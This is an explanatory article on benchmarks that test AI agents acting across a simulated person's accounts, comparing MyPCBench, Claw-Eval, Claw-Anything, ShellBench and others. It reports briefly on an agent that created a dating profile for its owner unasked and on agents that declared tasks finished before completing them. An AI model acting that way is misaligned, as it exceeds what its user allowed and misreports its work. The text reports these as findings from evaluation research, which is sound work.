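# Benchmarks for AI agents that act across a user's personal accounts

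## What a personal-assistant agent is and how a test of one works

A personal-assistant agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person using that person's own accounts. It operates the software itself and can search email, move a calendar appointment, answer a message, order groceries or pay a friend back. A benchmark for these agents consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment to run them in, and a method for deciding whether the agent did each task correctly. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and to find out which kinds of tasks the models still fail.

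### Agents, harnesses and services

In this field, an "agent" is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions in software, step by step. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes it results and keeps its working history. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs. For example, if a bank offered a payment tool, the model might write `send_payment(to="Pam Beesly", amount=100)`. The harness would recognise the call, make the payment and return the bank's reply to the model as text. The model then writes its next call, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness stops it.

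Models and harnesses can be paired in many ways. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks, pairs twelve models with five harnesses to see how much each choice matters, and calls each pairing a configuration. A benchmark score therefore belongs to a configuration, even when people attribute it to the model alone.

A service is one account or application that the agent can read or change, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a bank account. User state is everything that the services and devices hold about the user at a given moment. An event log is a dated record of what the user did over time. If the user makes a dentist's appointment on Monday and deletes it on Thursday, the appointment is no longer in the user state, but both actions remain in the event log.

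An agent can operate a device through the command line or the graphical interface. On the command line, it sends typed commands or tool calls and gets text back. With the graphical interface, the harness sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model responds with a tap, a click at certain pixel coordinates or some typing. The command line is fast and exact, but many consumer services don't accept commands from outside programs. The graphical interface works wherever a person could use the screen, but it takes many small steps. A payment that takes one tool call may take a dozen clicks, any of which can land on the wrong button.

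### Assistants that stay on

OpenClaw, the assistant that made this kind of software popular, is a harness in the terms above because its model comes from elsewhere. *The lobster in the machine*, a United Nations University article, describes it as one long-lived process that links the user's chat apps and tools to an external language model. By default, it also reads a checklist every 30 minutes, so it can find work without a new message from the user. This feature is one reason benchmark designers have become interested in proactive tasks, in which the agent must notice a need the user has not stated.

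The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 for jobs like managing calendars and summarising email, and *Agents Unleashed* dates its sudden popularity to late January 2026, after a post on the technology site Hacker News. By July OpenClaw was reporting 4.5 million new "claws", or installations, a week, though this is weak evidence of how many people kept using them. Microsoft then announced always-on agents built with OpenClaw's technology, and Meta launched a personal agent named Muse in August. Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's earnings call of 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Some of them may not use Muse regularly, but according to Koc and colleagues, users often connected their email and calendars, and shopping was the most common use.

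### One errand from start to finish

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on errands like these, using a Linux desktop with 17 imitation web applications. The desktop is filled with the records of Michael Scott, the office manager in the American television comedy *The Office*. He is the test's persona, the invented person whose accounts, habits and contacts fill the environment. The researchers adapted the 184 tasks from real requests by going through 2,749 anonymised use cases from the OpenClaw community's chat server and rewriting the suitable ones to fit Michael's life.

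One of the simpler tasks begins "Zelle Pam a hundred bucks." (Zelle is an American service for sending money between bank accounts.) Michael wants to pay Pam back for covering him last weekend. The agent should first check that Pam Beesly is among his contacts in HooliChat, an imitation of WhatsApp. It should then send the money from his bank, Gringotts, an imitation of Chase, and include a memo. Even this task has a cross-service dependency, meaning that information or an action in one service is necessary for acting correctly in another. Here, the agent needs the HooliChat contact list to know whether to make the payment in Gringotts.

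The run starts when the harness loads the environment. The desktop runs in a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on another computer. The harness saves a snapshot after the machine's first boot and starts every task from it, so the messages, bank balances and browser bookmarks are always as the designers set them. Michael is already logged in to his accounts, so the agent doesn't need to handle passwords.

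Next the model receives Michael's request along with standing instructions, which give his name and email address and list the applications with a few words on what each is for. The list puts Gringotts under personal banking, so the model doesn't have to guess which application might handle a Zelle payment. The instructions also require the model to finish the job and verify the result before stopping.

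Then the loop begins. The harness takes a screenshot of the desktop and sends it to the model, the model replies with an action, the harness carries out the action, and a new screenshot shows what changed. The actions are the ones a person has at a desk: click, type, press a key, scroll, drag, wait. A sound run of the Pam errand might go like this:

1. The agent opens HooliChat from the dock, searches for Pam Beesly and finds her.
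2. It opens Firefox, follows the bookmark to Gringotts and looks for the Zelle page.
3. It picks Pam as the recipient, enters $100 and writes a memo, perhaps "Thanks for last weekend", since Michael left the wording open.
4. It sends the payment and looks at the next screenshot to make sure that the bank accepted it.
5. It tells Michael in a sentence what it did, and then emits the word DONE.

An agent that finds a task impossible can output FAIL instead. Each run is limited to 100 turns, where a turn is one call to the model. The harness keeps the full text of the model's past actions but only the 20 latest screenshots. This hardly matters for a short task like paying Pam, but on an errand that takes 80 turns, the model can no longer see the first screens and has to rely on whatever it wrote down about them.

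The agents in this benchmark can also run shell commands, so an agent could try to look up Pam without opening HooliChat's window. Jang and colleagues tested four of their six models both with and without the shell. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes or varies one part of the set-up to see how the score changes.

A common way to judge whether the agent succeeded is to run a checker, a program that inspects the final state or output, after the agent stops. For the Pam errand, a checker could search the bank's database for one new transfer, to the right person, for the right amount, with a memo attached. That would catch most mistakes, such as a payment of $1,000 or a payment to the wrong Pam. It would miss a skipped contact check, because looking someone up changes nothing in HooliChat. Since Pam really is in Michael's world, an agent that pays her without checking leaves the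 bank in the same state as one that checks first.

Jang and colleagues therefore grade the whole run. Each task has a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a second language model, called the judge, decides whether each criterion is met. The judge grades one criterion at a time, using the request, the agent's full list of actions and the screenshots in order, and returns "success" or "failure". This lets it check whether the agent opened HooliChat before sending the money. Its instructions are to fail a criterion if a later step undoes the correct result.

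Finally, the harness restores the snapshot, which returns the $100 to Michael's account, removes the memo, and lets the next task start from the same desktop. Without this reset, changes from one task would carry over to the next. A second model given the Pam errand would find a recent $100 transfer to Pam in the bank history and might reasonably act as if Michael had already paid her.

### Why tests use simulated accounts

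Testing the agent on a real person's accounts would be more realistic, but privacy is an obstacle. A real mailbox contains medical letters, salary slips and messages from people who never agreed to take part in an experiment, and other researchers would need to download the benchmark to rerun it. Even requests without any account data are sensitive. Koc and colleagues based their tasks on more than 10 million queries from users who had opted in to research and had been asked not to disclose private information, yet they still cannot release the dataset. Michael Scott is fictional, so using his accounts exposes nobody's private information. Running the imitation applications inside the virtual machine also keeps whatever the agent types into a form off the live web.

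Testing on real accounts would also cause damage. Zelle payments and emails are very hard to take back once sent. Six models attempted the Pam errand in the main experiment of Jang and colleagues, so if all six had succeeded with real accounts, Michael would have lost $600. Other errands would have left restaurants holding tables for guests who didn't exist. Mistakes would be worse, and testers need to be able to watch them happen. UNU's collection of OpenClaw stories includes one about an agent that created a dating profile for its owner without being asked and began screening matches. In a simulation, testers can record a mistake like that and then reset the accounts.

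The last problem is that real accounts change. New mail arrives, prices move, and a bank redesigns its payment page. If one model runs on Monday and another on Thursday, a gap between their scores could come from the models or from the accounts, and no one can recreate Monday's accounts to check. A snapshot removes this doubt because both models start from the same data.

Some researchers accept these difficulties for the sake of realism. ClawBench, for example, runs 153 everyday tasks on live websites. But Jang and colleagues point out that tests on the live web tend to leave out sites that require a login or personal information, which are the sites a personal assistant most needs. Simulations leave out some tasks too. They had to drop requests such as "call my mom", which no virtual machine can fulfil, and any request that needed an application outside their 17.

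### What a score counts, and what "narrow" and "static" mean

The commonest score for agents is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. If a benchmark has $T$ tasks, and the agent makes $n_i$ attempts at task $i$ and succeeds in $c_i$ of them, then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{c_i}{n_i}.$$

When every task gets the same number of attempts, pass@1 is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Repeated attempts are useful because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same snapshot can differ from the first click. Suppose an agent tries the Pam errand three times, succeeding twice and forgetting the memo once. The errand contributes two thirds to pass@1, but counts as solved under pass@3 (at least one success in three) and as unsolved under pass^3 (three out of three). Jang and colleagues ran each task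 only once per model, so they rely only on the large gaps between models.

A benchmark is narrow if the agent sees only a small part of a user's life: a few services, one device, little history, and often only the records the task requires. A narrow version of the Pam errand would have a chat app with three contacts and a bank account with no past transfers, so the agent could hardly pick the wrong person. On Michael's desktop, it has to navigate 17 applications and a bank history of 1,812 transactions. Narrow benchmarks are useful because failures in a small environment are easy to diagnose, but a good score on one is little evidence that the agent can find the right record among thousands.

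A benchmark is static if nothing in the accounts changes while the agent works, except as a result of the agent's actions. A benchmark can be both broad and static, and MyPCBench comes close to being both. Ordering food there adds a charge to Michael's bank account, and an optional feature lets a language model answer chat messages as his contacts, but both are reactions to something the agent did. Real accounts also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Halfway through the errand, Pam might write to Michael that Jim has already paid her back. An agent that had checked HooliChat a minute earlier and did not look again would still send her the hundred dollars.

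## What narrow benchmarks show the agent and what they leave out

Researchers were testing agents on simulated accounts well before OpenClaw, but their benchmarks vary widely in how much information those accounts contain.

### The suites of 2024

WorkBench has 690 workplace requests over five databases. As Koc and colleagues summarise it, a checker compares the databases after the run with the state they should be in if the agent did the job properly. The agent can take any route, but each request needs a known correct outcome, so a vague errand like "find a good evening for dinner with Jim" fits badly. OfficeBench, with 300 tasks, focuses on moving between documents, spreadsheets, a calendar and email. An agent might have to take figures from a spreadsheet, write them up and send the result to a colleague.

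AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues also released in 2024, is closer to a personal assistant's job. It has simplified versions of nine apps: Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, a phone and a file system. The apps use 101 database tables with about 370,000 rows representing around 100 invented users, according to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models that uses AppWorld as a test. *Position* (2026) explains that these users have relatives and roommates, so a request can mention "my roommates" and the agent must find out who they are.

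An agent works in AppWorld by writing Python code that calls the apps' 457 APIs, the commands that an app offers to other programs. A made-up request in AppWorld's style might be, "The internet bill is in my email. Ask my roommates for their shares on Venmo." The agent first reads the documentation for Gmail's search command, then searches for the bill and finds that it is for $90. Next, it looks through the phone's contacts and finds two people marked as roommates. Three people live in the flat, so each share is $30. Finally, it writes a short loop that sends a $30 Venmo request to each roommate. Each step needs the output of an earlier one, because the agent can't fill in the amount without the bill or the recipients without the contacts.

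A checker for this errand would look for two new Venmo requests with the right recipients and amounts. AppWorld's tests also fail a run if the agent changes something the user didn't ask it to change. An agent that sent both requests correctly and then deleted the bill from Gmail would fail, which seems right for software with access to somebody's mailbox.

AppWorld's 750 tasks are variations on 250 scenarios. More than half (417) form a "challenge" set that requires apps absent from the training tasks, so the agent has to learn an unfamiliar app from its documentation. However, an average task uses only 1.8 apps and takes about ten API calls and 50 lines of code. AppWorld holds a lot of data, but each task uses only a small part of it.

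### The command-line suites of spring 2026

Once OpenClaw became popular, people had to decide which model to connect to it. Kilo Code, a software company that sells access to more than 500 models, built PinchBench to help its customers choose, according to its *Claw-some AI Agent Testing*. The February 2026 version of PinchBench had 23 tasks, and a later one had 53. Some are close to trivial. One checks that the agent can reply to a greeting. Another requires it to turn a plain-language request into a calendar file, and the agent can pass without looking at any existing appointments. Other tasks involve sorting an inbox, looking up share prices, reading PDFs and recalling something from memory.

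QwenClawBench, from Alibaba's model-building team Qwen, has 100 tasks in eight domains. A checker scores some tasks, a judge scores others, and the rest use a weighted average of both. In the combined tasks, the judge's marks count only if the checker's score reaches 75%. If the checker has a weight of 60% and the judge 40%, an agent that gets 70% from the checker and 95% from the judge scores 42%, instead of the 80% a plain weighted average would give. This stops a well-written answer from making up for a missing file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the twelve models on the leaderboard in June 2026 with a score of 60.5.

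*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most thoroughly documented of these suites, has 300 tasks: 161 general errands, 101 tasks with video, images or documents, and 38 conversations in which a simulated user wants professional advice. Only 191 of the tasks call any of the suite's 19 imitation services, which include mail, contacts, a calendar, notes, a to-do list, finance and a customer database. Some tasks appear in both Chinese and English, so there are 245 distinct scenarios.

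Each run starts in a fresh container, an isolated workspace that holds only the files for that task. The imitation services run outside it and keep their own logs of every request they receive. After the agent stops, the harness brings in the grading scripts and computes

$$\text{score} = \text{safety} \times (0.8 \times \text{completion} + 0.2 \times \text{robustness}).$$

Completion is the weighted share of the rubric that the agent satisfied. Safety drops to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action, such as emailing someone it wasn't authorised to contact. Robustness measures recovery from injected errors, such as a service that briefly stops responding. A score of 0.75 counts as a pass.

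Claw-Eval's main results come from runs without injected errors, where robustness is automatically 1. This adds 0.2 to the agent's score, so it can pass with a completion of 0.69. A task counted as solved in Claw-Eval may still have almost a third of its rubric unmet, whereas ShellBench requires every criterion to be met. Comparing pass rates between the two is therefore risky.

Here is how some of the models did on the 161 general errands, with three attempts at each. The average score gives partial credit, while the other two columns count passes.

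| Model | pass^3 | pass@3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.2 | 91.3 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 65.8 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
| GPT 5.6 sol | 62.9 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 60.2 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.7 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

Newer models improve more at solving a task once than at solving it every time. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) rose by 10.5 points, while the share solved in all three (pass^3) rose by 4.4. None of these models is still at the frontier, and Opus 4.8 was already close to the suite's maximum pass@3 score.

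Some tasks that depend on information from two services are still very hard, even with few records. In one, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about Friday's budget review, and the contact list contains three people named Zhang, in engineering, marketing and finance. The agent should ask which one the user means. Nine of the 14 models in the main experiment scored zero on all three attempts because they picked a Zhang and sent the message. Another task has a to-do list with items due on days that the calendar shows as full. Each service is consistent on its own, so the agent has to notice the clash between them and propose new dates. No model passed this task on any attempt.

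### How much user data each suite holds

*Claw-Anything* (2026) compares its benchmark, which gives the agent months of a simulated person's activity, with six earlier suites. The comparison counts the services each task uses and the words of user data the agent can access, including stored records and any event log.

One row of this comparison wrongly lists ClawBench as a command-line suite with 313 tasks, citing *ClawBench* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). That paper describes 153 browser tasks on 144 live websites. A second version added 130 tasks, according to the dataset page, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, but that brings the total to only 283. The row's figures may belong to a different suite with a similar name.

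The remaining rows are below, with AppWorld added from the ProST paper. WildClawBench is another suite for OpenClaw-style agents, and ClawMark's tasks run over several simulated days.

| Suite | Tasks | Services per task: average (maximum) | User data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 750 | 1.8 | about 370,000 database rows in total |
| PinchBench | 53 | 0.1 (3) | 1,700 words per task |
| ClawMark | 100 | 3.9 (5) | 2,000 words per task |
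| WildClawBench | 60 | 0.5 (3) | 2,600 words per task |
| Claw-Eval | 300 | 1.3 (6) | 5,300 words per task |
| QwenClawBench | 100 | 0.3 (6) | 12,100 words per task |
| Claw-Anything | 200 | 10.1 (18) | 191,700 words per task |

A model can read all of Claw-Eval's 5,300 words before it does anything. With Claw-Anything's 191,700 words, an agent has to decide where to search, when to stop, and which of several similar records is the right one. Narrow suites barely test these decisions. They also leave out the event log, so they can't include tasks that depend on something the user did and later undid, like the deleted dentist's appointment. None of the five 2026 suites above Claw-Anything in the table requires the agent to work on a phone's screen.

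Claw-Anything includes an event log of 83,700 words, and Claw-Eval has no such log. Even without the log, Claw-Anything's stored records come to 108,000 words, about twenty times as many as in Claw-Eval.

The service counts are harder to interpret. PinchBench's average of 0.1 means that most of its tasks use no service, so they test work with files and the web more than work across accounts. Claw-Eval's average of 1.3 includes the 109 tasks that call no service, many of which involve things like finding a moment in a video. If the averages cover the same calls, the tasks that do use services need about two each, which is a fairer number to compare with 10.1 but still only about a fifth of it. Word counts are also a poor measure of how much there is to look through in an eight-minute video.

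The comparison covers six other benchmarks, all recent suites for OpenClaw-style agents. It omits AppWorld, which had nine apps and hundreds of thousands of records two years earlier. Those records cover about 100 users, and some may be things like shop listings, so the total isn't comparable with one person's 191,700 words. Koc and colleagues also don't credit AppWorld with a realistic, complex workspace. But AppWorld does show that not all environments were small before 2026. MyPCBench, the source of the Pam errand, gives its agent 17 applications and a graphical interface, and ShellBench's workspaces contain a median of 188 files.

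A paper that introduces a benchmark suite naturally compares it with others on the features that explain why it was built. Ye and colleagues compare suites on six features, and only Claw-Eval fully supports all six. Koc and colleagues compare 27 suites, and only ShellBench has every feature they chose. Such tables also go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues list Claw-Eval with 139 tasks and 15 services, but it now has more than twice as many tasks.

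MiniMax M2.7, the only model in the main results of both Claw-Eval and Claw-Anything, scored much lower on Claw-Anything, which includes more user data. It solved 72.0% of Claw-Eval's general errands at least once and 49.7% all three times, compared with 28.5% and 3.5% of tasks on Claw-Anything. Claw-Anything's grading approach is based on Claw-Eval's, which makes this comparison better than most. But the tasks, harness and judge all differ, so the drop can't be attributed to the amount of data alone. Scores also differ between narrow suites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 81.3 on Claw-Eval's general errands and 60.5 on QwenClawBench, although both environments are small.

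### Why researchers still build small tests

Small tests are cheap to run. One attempt at a general Claw-Eval task with Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about $0.47 and takes a minute and a half. Three attempts at all 161 general tasks cost roughly $230. On ClawBench, which uses live websites, the same model costs $7.51 per task, or about $1,150 for one run of the full suite. With a cheaper model like Gemini 3 Flash, a Claw-Eval attempt costs five cents, so a student or hobbyist can afford repeated testing.

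Ablations are also practical because a few hundred extra runs cost little. Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at three levels of reasoning effort, and its pass^3 rose from 32.3% at the lowest to 55.9% at the highest. GPT-5.4 hardly changed. A leaderboard that ran every model at low effort would have understated what Gemini can do.

In another experiment, the imitation services were set to fail at random, with up to 60% of calls returning an error or a delay. Pass@3, the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in three attempts, stayed almost flat. Pass^3, the share it completes in all three, fell by as much as 24 points, so the agents could still complete most of the same tasks but not reliably. This experiment requires imitation services because testers can't make a real bank's systems fail.

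A small environment does not by itself make a benchmark reproducible. PinchBench's tasks are small, but they run on a working OpenClaw installation and include research on share prices through web search, so two runs a month apart may use different software and retrieve different web pages. Claw-Eval resets its services and their logs between runs, and Ye and colleagues use their own simple harness because products like OpenClaw change between releases.

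The best argument for small tests is that they make failures easy to explain. If an agent messages the wrong Zhang in a test with one email and one short contact list, we can easily see that it saw three candidates and guessed. In a mailbox with thousands of messages, the same mistake could have come from a poor search, an old signature or a contact list the agent never opened.

Ye and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They read 100 failed runs, agreed on eight kinds of failure, and had a language model sort the 648 cases in which a model failed a general errand on all three attempts. The most common problem, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. Wrong values in an otherwise valid call, such as the wrong recipient, made up 17.6%. In another 14.2%, the agent declared the job finished before completing all the required steps. Choosing the wrong tool accounted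 for only 2.5%, so developers would improve these models much more by getting them to read the records first than by teaching them which tool to pick.

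## How a simulated person's accounts are filled

A broad environment needs thousands of records about one person, and those records have to agree with each other. If the booking has a trip starting on Friday and the calendar has it starting on Saturday, even a careful agent can get the date wrong. Three benchmarks deal with this in different ways. MyPCBench uses an ordinary program to fill the accounts of its simulated person, Michael Scott, from one long description of him. In Claw-Anything, a language model makes up a person's life one event at a time. For ShellBench, developers write each workspace separately.

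### One file describes Michael Scott

Everything on Michael's desktop starts from a text file with sixteen sections, including ones on his contacts, money, trips, routines, work projects, taxes, shopping and browsing habits. Each contact's entry includes their birthday, how often they talk to Michael and how they write messages. Because Michael is a television character, Jang and colleagues could use coding agents to fill in much of his life from the show.

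A Python program reads the file and runs a series of smaller programs, called seeders, that each write one kind of data. One seeder fills the databases of the 17 web applications. Others write the mailbox, the calendar, the Firefox history and a folder with expense reports, travel itineraries and drafts of Michael's CV.

Michael's trip to Philadelphia is an example of consistency across applications. Cheskepdia, the imitation Airbnb, has a booking for his stay, and his bank account shows two charges. His calendar has a block for the trip, and Dinoco, the imitation Delta, has two boarding passes. His Travel folder holds three emails, some of his HooliChat messages mention the trip, and his browser history shows a search for the Radisson Blu Warwick. If Michael asks what the trip cost him, the agent can take the dates from the calendar, look for charges around those dates and compare them with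 the emails. The records should fit together whichever one it opens first. In a carelessly built environment, a charge might fall a week after the trip, and the agent couldn't tell which record was wrong.

The records agree because each event has a single entry in the persona file, and every seeder reads that entry. For example, the entry for a dinner with Holly at Cooper's Seafood House, at 7:30 pm on 28 March 2026, lists five applications that should contain a trace of it. One seeder writes the restaurant reservation and the bank charge, another blocks out the evening in the calendar, and another writes a chat message in which Michael begs Jim for advice on what to wear. The browser seeder adds four searches, including "what wine goes with steak date night", which is slightly odd before dinner at a seafood restaurant. The program ensures that the date and place match everywhere, but it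 can't ensure that the free text makes sense.

The program is also deterministic: the same input always gives the same output. Each seeder generates random numbers from a starting point based on the persona's name and the seeder's name, so the sequence never changes. By default, the program dates Michael's records relative to the day of the build so that they look current. Researchers who want their own builds to be byte-for-byte identical have to fix that date.

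The finished applications hold about 42,000 rows in 226 database tables, but not all of these rows are Michael's history. The records that Jang and colleagues itemise, such as 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and 402 food deliveries, add up to about 19,000, including 10,746 web page visits. Much of the rest is presumably stock for the imitation shops and services, like the 4,128 reservation slots in the restaurant app. Jang and colleagues' project page describes another build with about 18,000 rows and 17,000 personal records. The larger build has more than twice as many rows, but only about a tenth more records of Michael's own life (though twice as many emails). The larger build is still large for this field. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents on long monitoring jobs, has ten imitation applications and 100 invented people but only 260 emails.

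A deep history allows some new kinds of questions. In one task, Michael wants to know what he usually tips on food delivery. No record contains the answer, so the agent has to work it out from his past orders. Eleven of the 184 tasks require the agent to infer a habit like this. Another 25 require it to reconcile several sources, for example to find out whether Michael can afford both Jamaica and Barbados on his credit card. The persona file also has a section for planted contradictions, which are meant to mislead agents that stop at the first source they find.

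A coding agent drafted the rubric for each task, and at least two of the researchers then ran the task from start to finish on the live machine. They checked that every person and place in the request exists there, that the machine alone provides the answer, that screenshots are enough to check each criterion, and that the task isn't a near-copy of another. All 184 tasks passed, which could mean that the earlier filtering worked well or that the researchers were lenient with their own tasks.

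### A life made up one event at a time

*Claw-Anything* defines an environment as a combination of four parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{F}, \mathcal{L})$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the persona, including the user's preferences. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of devices, which are Linux computers with a command line and Android phones with a graphical interface. $\mathcal{F}$ contains the records in each service, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the event log, which covers more than three months. The code published with *Claw-Anything* has 35 imitation services, although one passage in the paper gives more than forty.

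One of the personas is Abdullah Rashid, a senior engineer on huge Saudi construction projects. He manages a field team of 40, keeps a numbered list of lessons in a worn leather notebook, and refuses to sign off on technical answers that he hasn't checked on site. At the start, he has a biography but no emails, appointments or contacts, so $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are both empty. The designers supply a pool of task templates $\mathcal{S}$, a pool of noise templates $\mathcal{N}$, a number of rounds $R$, and a list of the rounds in which the program should try to produce a task. In each round $r$, the following happens:

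1. The program draws a template $e$, either from $\mathcal{S}$ or from $\mathcal{N}$. A setting called the noise ratio controls how often it draws noise.
2. A language model adapts the template to Abdullah, which turns $e$ into a specific event $\tilde{e}$. Its prompt includes his work schedule, his current problems and a summary of his existing records, so the event can involve people he already knows.
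3. The model writes out what the event leaves behind. This consists of new stored records $\Delta\mathcal{F}$, new log entries $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ and additions to the persona $\Delta\mathcal{P}$.
4. The program merges these into the environment, so that $\mathcal{F} \leftarrow \mathcal{F} \cup \Delta\mathcal{F}$, and likewise for $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{P}$.
5. If $r$ is on the list, the program saves a snapshot $X_r$ of the environment. From the snapshot, a model writes a request $Q_r$, and then a checker $V_r$ and a reference answer $A_{\text{ref},r}$. An automatic filter examines the result, and the program keeps the task only if it passes.

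Over many rounds, the events begin to build on each other. One addition to Abdullah's persona describes a series of decisions about the schedule for a bridge and links to 16 records in seven services, including emails, calendar events, to-do items and payments. In the published code, one command builds the environment, using 30 rounds in the example. A second command then generates up to 20 tasks from the finished environment, so all of them can share one history.

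The task templates describe common conflicts, such as clashing appointments or a lack of money. In a template called "Hidden information conflict", the obvious source shows nothing wrong, but a less official one reveals a problem. In a made-up example, Abdullah's calendar shows a concrete pour on Thursday, and he asks the agent to confirm it with the crew. But the supplier emailed an hour ago to say that the mixing plant has broken down, so if the agent relies on the calendar, 40 people will be left waiting for concrete that won't arrive. Under the template, the agent should notice how official and current the calendar entry is, search for other sources, and find the email. It should then consider who sent the email and when, look for confirmation elsewhere, and explain in its answer that the email changed the conclusion.

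The right decision can also depend on the persona. According to the template's notes, a delivery rider should trust other riders' messages about traffic more than the platform's navigation, while an executive should trust a secretary's confirmation more than informal messages. Designers can therefore get a lot of variety from one template, but the judgments about whom each user should trust come from a language model, and a real executive might disagree with them.

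Noise templates describe routine activity unrelated to the task. Some noise events are ephemeral, and only the event log records them, such as when Abdullah looks through his inbox or browses his calendar. Others leave a trace in the services, such as a deleted note, a discarded draft or a cancelled to-do item. These traces give an agent more to read and can also mislead it, since it could mistake the cancelled item for a live one.

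In the ablations, success rates fell every time the designers increased the proportion of noise. They also fell steadily with more simulation rounds and markedly with more conflicts between services. *Claw-Anything* treats these results as a sign that the environments are realistic, but I don't think lower scores alone show that, since filling a mailbox with random text would probably lower them too.

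The noise result shows that irrelevant material makes agents fail tasks they could otherwise do. The effect of extra rounds is harder to interpret. Each round adds records, log entries and personal details together, so the lower scores could come from the volume of text rather than a richer persona.

The automatic filter first applies fixed rules to catch requests that mention services or tools that don't exist. A language model then uses the environment and the reference solution to judge whether the task is solvable and whether the checker fits the request. For the 200 benchmark tasks, a strong agent also received the reference solution and tried to carry it out. If it succeeded, human reviewers focused on whether the request, environment and checker matched. If it failed, they decided whether to revise the task or discard it. The designers skipped this step for another 2,000 environments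 made for training models. Meta also trains on simulated lives, and those in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) have 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of correspondence.

### Workspaces written by people

ShellBench's tasks start from 10,456,576 queries that people sent to personal assistants. Koc and colleagues used an embedding model to turn each query into a list of numbers, with similar queries getting similar numbers. They then grouped the queries using K-means clustering, a standard method that sorts points around shared centres. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 queries from each of the 250 largest clusters, rejected 17 clusters as incoherent, and wrote a short scenario for each of the remaining 233. The 25,000 queries it read were only about a quarter of one percent of the total. Because they came from the largest clusters, they covered the most common kinds of request, but rare requests had little chance of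 becoming tasks.

An independent developer then took a scenario and built an environment for it, with applications and the kinds of files the user might have. After an automated check for realism, two people separately accepted or rejected the environment. The developer wrote the full task, with a rubric or a set of tests, only after this review. A second automated review used trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to assess the task's difficulty and fairness. Finally, two senior reviewers examined the task independently, and both had to accept it. More than three rejections ruled a task out permanently, so developers couldn't keep adjusting a bad task until it passed.

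Several of these steps used GPT-6.1 Sol, which was later both one of the models tested and the judge. The trial runs could have lowered its score if reviewers dropped tasks that were too easy for it, or raised its score if they dropped tasks it couldn't do. Koc and colleagues could have avoided this doubt by using models outside the comparison to select tasks.

In one of the finished tasks, the agent has to find a restaurant where Zainab and three friends can eat after work. The workspace has 180 files, including 44 in the inbox, 26 saved web pages and 13 leftovers from an old laptop. A saved page lists Marlowe Bistro as open until ten, but an email from that afternoon reports a private party. Baan Thai has a free table, but only at the more distant of its two branches. Cicoria costs £38 a head, within the £35 to £38 the group usually spends, but a 13.5% service charge brings it to about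 £43. That leaves Kesar Kitchen, which has confirmed a table for four and noted the group's allergies.

Most ShellBench tasks contain complications such as outdated records, similar-looking accounts and, in some cases, malicious instructions, according to *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026). The median request across the 90 tasks with rubrics has only 43 words, so it gives the agent little help in deciding which files matter.

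Language models can write file collections too. In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026), a model expands a short persona, such as a financial adviser who compares types of investment, into a detailed profile, plans the folders and file names, and then writes the files. This is much easier to repeat a thousand times than ShellBench's procedure, which needs a developer for every workspace.

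### Consistency, realism and cost

MyPCBench has the strongest guarantee of consistency, at least for events in its shared list. Claw-Anything relies on instructing a language model to keep the records consistent. For instance, a customer who appears in an email must also exist in the customer database, and a product in a support ticket must exist in the inventory. The model can make mistakes, especially as it works from a summary of the earlier records. Accidental contradictions would be unusually harmful here because the tasks are about finding contradictions, and an agent might get no credit for reporting a real one that nobody had planned. ShellBench depends on its reviewers to notice such problems, which is feasible with 180 files but wouldn't be with Michael's 42,000 rows.

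*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a compromise between filling the accounts with a program and filling them with a language model. Coding agents plan a day in the persona's life and write it as a fixed set of changes, which a program can replay with the same result every time. A separate agent then checks the accounts and files against the plan. The planning agent also sees how often the persona used each application on earlier days, which encourages it to vary them.

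ShellBench's requests are probably the most realistic, since its scenarios come from millions of real ones. MyPCBench's tasks also began as real requests, but from a single OpenClaw community. Claw-Anything builds each task around a conflict template, so its simulated users probably face more contradictions than most people do in a normal week. Its data prompt also specifies "enterprise business data", and services like a helpdesk and an inventory make the accounts look more like an office's than a household's.

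It is harder to judge whether the records are realistic, because none of the three papers compares its invented accounts or files with those of a real person. The records may be messy in different ways from a real user's. The Michael Scott accounts have a further problem, because language models have probably been trained on a lot of text about *The Office* and may be able to identify Pam before opening any application.

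The three benchmarks require work at different stages. Most of the work in MyPCBench went into the 17 applications, which Jang and colleagues built with the coding tool Claude Code. They describe adding a persona as a one-file change, but the existing tasks name Michael's friends and restaurants, so a new persona would also need new tasks, rubrics and reviews. Adding an environment to Claw-Anything mainly takes more calls to a language model, though verifying its tasks would add human work. ShellBench is labor-intensive throughout because every accepted task needed a developer and four reviewers, for a total of 400 approvals across 100 tasks, plus the time spent on rejected ones.

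### Unsolvable tasks and wrong checkers

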